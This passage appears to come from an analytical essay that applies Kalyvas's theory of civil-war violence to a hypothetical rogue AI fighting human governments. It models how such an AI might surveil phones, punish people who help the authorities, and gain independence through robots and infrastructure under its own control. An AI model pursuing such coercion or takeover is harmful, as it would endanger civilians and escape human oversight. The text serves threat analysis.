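The theory applies to both sides, so it also predicts that human governments would use targeted coercion, mainly in zone 2. Neighbours there could safely accuse one another of helping the AI, and some accusations would be false. Nothing in the wars described earlier suggests that a government would identify the right people just because its enemy was an AI.

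Kalyvas tested the model on killings, but an AI might freeze someone's bank account instead. The formula for defection still applies to milder punishments, although they deter fewer people. If the loss from being caught falls from 100 to 20 in the earlier example, the highest risk of being caught that an ordinary person will accept rises from 17 to 50 per cent. The evidence on homicide cannot show whether milder punishments would also be most common in zone 4.

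The prediction for zone 2 also depends on what people expect, since informers may stop informing if they think the rival will soon be stronger. Goldstein expects AI power to grow, perhaps in sudden jumps. If the public expects this too, human authorities could lose their informers before they lose any territory.

### What happens if the AI needs no informers?

An AI might be able to monitor people directly without posting officials among them. *Non-technical strategies for confronting a human-level AI* imagines a rogue AI that can routinely break into phones and other surveillance devices, and argues that this would give the AI constant insight into human plans.

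Let *m* be the chance that the AI detects a defector by monitoring, and *d* the chance that it learns of the defector through denunciation. The defector escapes only if both fail, which has a probability of (1 − *m*)(1 − *d*). The overall chance of detection is therefore

*p* = 1 − (1 − *m*)(1 − *d*).

At parity in the earlier example, the risk of capture, *p*, was 0.15. If all of that risk comes from denunciation, adding monitoring that detects half of all defectors raises *p* to 1 − 0.5 × 0.85, or about 0.58. This deters the ordinary person, whose threshold is 0.17, but not the committed person, whose threshold is 0.60.

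The formula assumes that monitoring and denunciation work independently. If neighbours named only people the AI had already detected, *p* would be 0.50, which would deter the same people. The result for the ordinary person depends more on the invented numbers. Defecting at parity was barely worthwhile for that person, so an *m* of 0.02 would be enough to prevent it. Deterring the committed person takes an *m* of about 0.53.

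Monitoring lets the AI identify people who help the human authorities without relying on informers, but it also deters some people from helping, so there are fewer to identify. Suppose 1,000 people in a town at parity are tempted to help the authorities, of whom 900 are ordinary, 90 are committed and 10 are martyrs. The table shows how many would help and how many of those the AI would identify, first with *d* at 0.15 and then with no denunciations.

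| Monitoring, *m* | Helpers if *d* = 0.15 | Identified | Helpers if *d* = 0 | Identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 150 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 100 | 36 | 100 | 25 |
| 0.50 | 100 | 58 | 100 | 50 |
| 0.70 | 10 | 7 | 10 | 7 |
| 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 9 |

If some people were already informing, monitoring at 0.50 cuts the number of people the AI could target from 150 to 58. If nobody was informing, as Kalyvas expects at parity, the same monitoring raises the number from 0 to 50. The number can also rise and fall as monitoring improves, because better monitoring first catches more of the people still helping and then deters another group from helping.

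With *d* at 0.15 and *m* at 0.50, monitoring increases the number of targets if more than about 26 per cent of those tempted to help are committed people or martyrs. Kalyvas thinks such people are a small minority, but an AI that threatened everyone's future might create more of them. The model therefore does not settle whether violence at parity would increase or decrease.

All these figures assume that people know how closely the AI is watching them. Monitoring deters people only if they believe it is happening, as with the Shining Path's informers. If people didn't know about the monitoring, all 1,000 would help the authorities and the AI would identify about 575 of them.

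### Finding people is not the same as reaching them

Kalyvas's *p* is the chance that a defector is both detected and punished. An AI that read everybody's messages would still have to reach the people it identified, just as the paramilitaries in Barrancabermeja had to reach the people on their lists. In the example where *m* is 0.50, the AI would have to punish at least 29 per cent of the people it detected to deter an ordinary person.

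Monitoring also produces false alarms. If the AI wrongly flagged 5 per cent of the 900 people it has deterred from helping the authorities, its list would include 45 innocent people alongside 58 real helpers. Punishing everyone on the list could still deter defection, but only while the public believed that most of them were guilty, as with the IRA's killings of supposed informers.

The real helpers would probably be harder to detect than everyone else. *Non-technical strategies for confronting a human-level AI* recommends that key decision-makers use secure communications to hide their intentions from an AI. If the 100 committed people and martyrs in the example avoided all monitored devices, the AI would learn of only 15 of them, through denunciations. The 45 innocent people would then make up three-quarters of its list. Kalyvas and Kocher described a similar problem in the Phoenix Program.

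Digital communication could also make denunciation safer. In the denunciation game, a villager at parity would start to inform if an anonymous message to the AI cut his risk of retaliation from 0.77 to below 0.33. Anonymity would protect him less if his quarrel with the person he denounced was common knowledge.

Human authorities might well have AI systems of their own. If each side had a 0.58 chance of catching its rival's helpers at parity, ordinary people in the example would help neither side. The prediction would then shift from widespread secret help for both sides, as in the baseline, to something closer to neutrality, at least among people who could stay safe by doing nothing.

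### Does digital surveillance make state violence more targeted?

Governments that monitor the internet provide a partial test of these ideas, because they can identify opponents without local informers. Gohdes (2020), in *Repression Technology*, argues that online surveillance lets a government target violence more precisely, particularly in areas it does not fully control. When the government restricts internet access, it loses that information and its violence becomes less targeted.

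Her research on Syria used machine learning to classify more than 60,000 records of killings by the regime as targeted or untargeted. Greater internet access was associated with more targeted killing. Internet shutdowns coincided with significantly more state violence, especially where opposition groups were actively challenging government forces.

The first result supports the model with monitoring over the baseline model, which predicts that governments will struggle to find individual opponents where their control is weak. It is also consistent with Kalyvas's later view that armed groups can get information without local denunciations. But killing can become more targeted without increasing. If shutdowns increase state violence, keeping the internet on might make that violence more targeted and also reduce it.

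Governments choose when to cut the internet, so it is hard to tell whether shutdowns cause the violence that follows. Miner (2025), in *Strategic disruptions*, counts 1,118 government shutdowns in 77 countries since 2016 and examines where they occur in India, which has had more than any other country. Most of the Indian shutdowns took place in areas with less support for the ruling party, after opposition violence and before military violence escalated. A government planning an offensive may cut communications to disrupt its opponents, in which case some of the later killing would have happened anyway.

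Syria may also be an unusually favourable place for surveillance. Gohdes (2024), in *Repression in the Digital Age*, groups it with Iran as a country with highly centralised digital infrastructure. An AI that had broken into only some networks would see less, and people could move their conversations to the others.

Evidence from Iraq concerns informers more than monitoring. Jacob Shapiro and Nils Weidmann found that insurgent violence fell as mobile phone coverage expanded, which they interpreted as evidence that information from civilians constrains insurgents. A phone lets someone pass on a tip without being seen with a soldier, so it should reduce the risk of retaliation in the denunciation game. Phones also let an army intercept calls, and the two effects are difficult to separate. The study measured insurgent violence, so it cannot show whether the government and its allies killed more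 or fewer civilians as their information improved.

AI can search far more messages, images and location records than human analysts can, but no field study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have measured how this affects the killing of civilians in contested areas. Small Wars Journal's *AI Enhanced Risks to Irregular Warfare* (2025) warns that AI could speed up irregular warfare until its operators can't control it, and harm the population. This is a forecast rather than evidence, but it identifies a way that better information could worsen targeting, because a force that acts faster has less time to check whether an accusation is true.

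To test how AI affects the pattern Kalyvas describes, researchers would need to know whom an AI system flagged, whom the force using it then attacked, and who controlled each place at the time. Armed forces have little reason to publish such records.

### Where the comparison with human wars may fail

In Kalyvas's model, armed groups avoid indiscriminate violence partly because it drives away people whose help they need. An AI might not need anyone's help. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) suggests that a rogue AI could take over humanoid robots to gain a physical foothold, and could eventually rebuild infrastructure under its exclusive control. An AI that still relied on people to repair computers and run power stations would be more like an ordinary armed group.

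In Zhukov's (2026) framework, an armed group can keep punishing civilians if its violence is precise enough to make them cooperate, or if it has "outside options" that mean it doesn't need their support. Monitoring could give an AI the precision, and robots could give it the outside options. With both, it would have less reason for restraint at parity than any of the groups Kalyvas studied.

However, an AI that did not need people might also have less reason to coerce them. If nothing civilians did for the human authorities could threaten the AI, it would gain nothing by deterring them from helping. Restraint would disappear while the motive for violence remained only if the AI needed no help from people but still feared the help they gave the authorities. If the AI did not intend to govern people at all, its violence would fall outside the theory, as genocide does.

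The model also defines control by place. Goldstein points out that AI systems may have no civilians, cities or physical territory of their own and may place little value on holding land. Metz (2024), in *The Challenges of Next-Gen Insurgency*, expects even human insurgents to be networked and to treat social media and the virtual world as central battlespaces. Someone in a town patrolled by human police might still depend on an AI for payments, power or communications, while a neighbour did not. The two would be in different zones, so a researcher would have to measure control person by person.

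Goldstein suggests giving AI systems physical territory, because both sides could then recognise a boundary and limit a war to one side of it. Territory would also make the conflict more like the ones Kalyvas studied, although the five zones would matter only where each side could still cross the boundary.

Even an AI with excellent information might be unable to protect the people who helped it. It could threaten someone by phone, but it might have no way to stop the police from coming to their door. If the police can still catch an ordinary person in zone 4 50 per cent of the time, instead of 5 per cent as in the earlier example, helping the AI brings an expected loss of 40 rather than a gain of 14.

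People would then have good reason not to help the AI openly, even where it could punish them at will. Such a place would resemble Barrancabermeja between 1998 and 2000, when neither side could keep residents safe.
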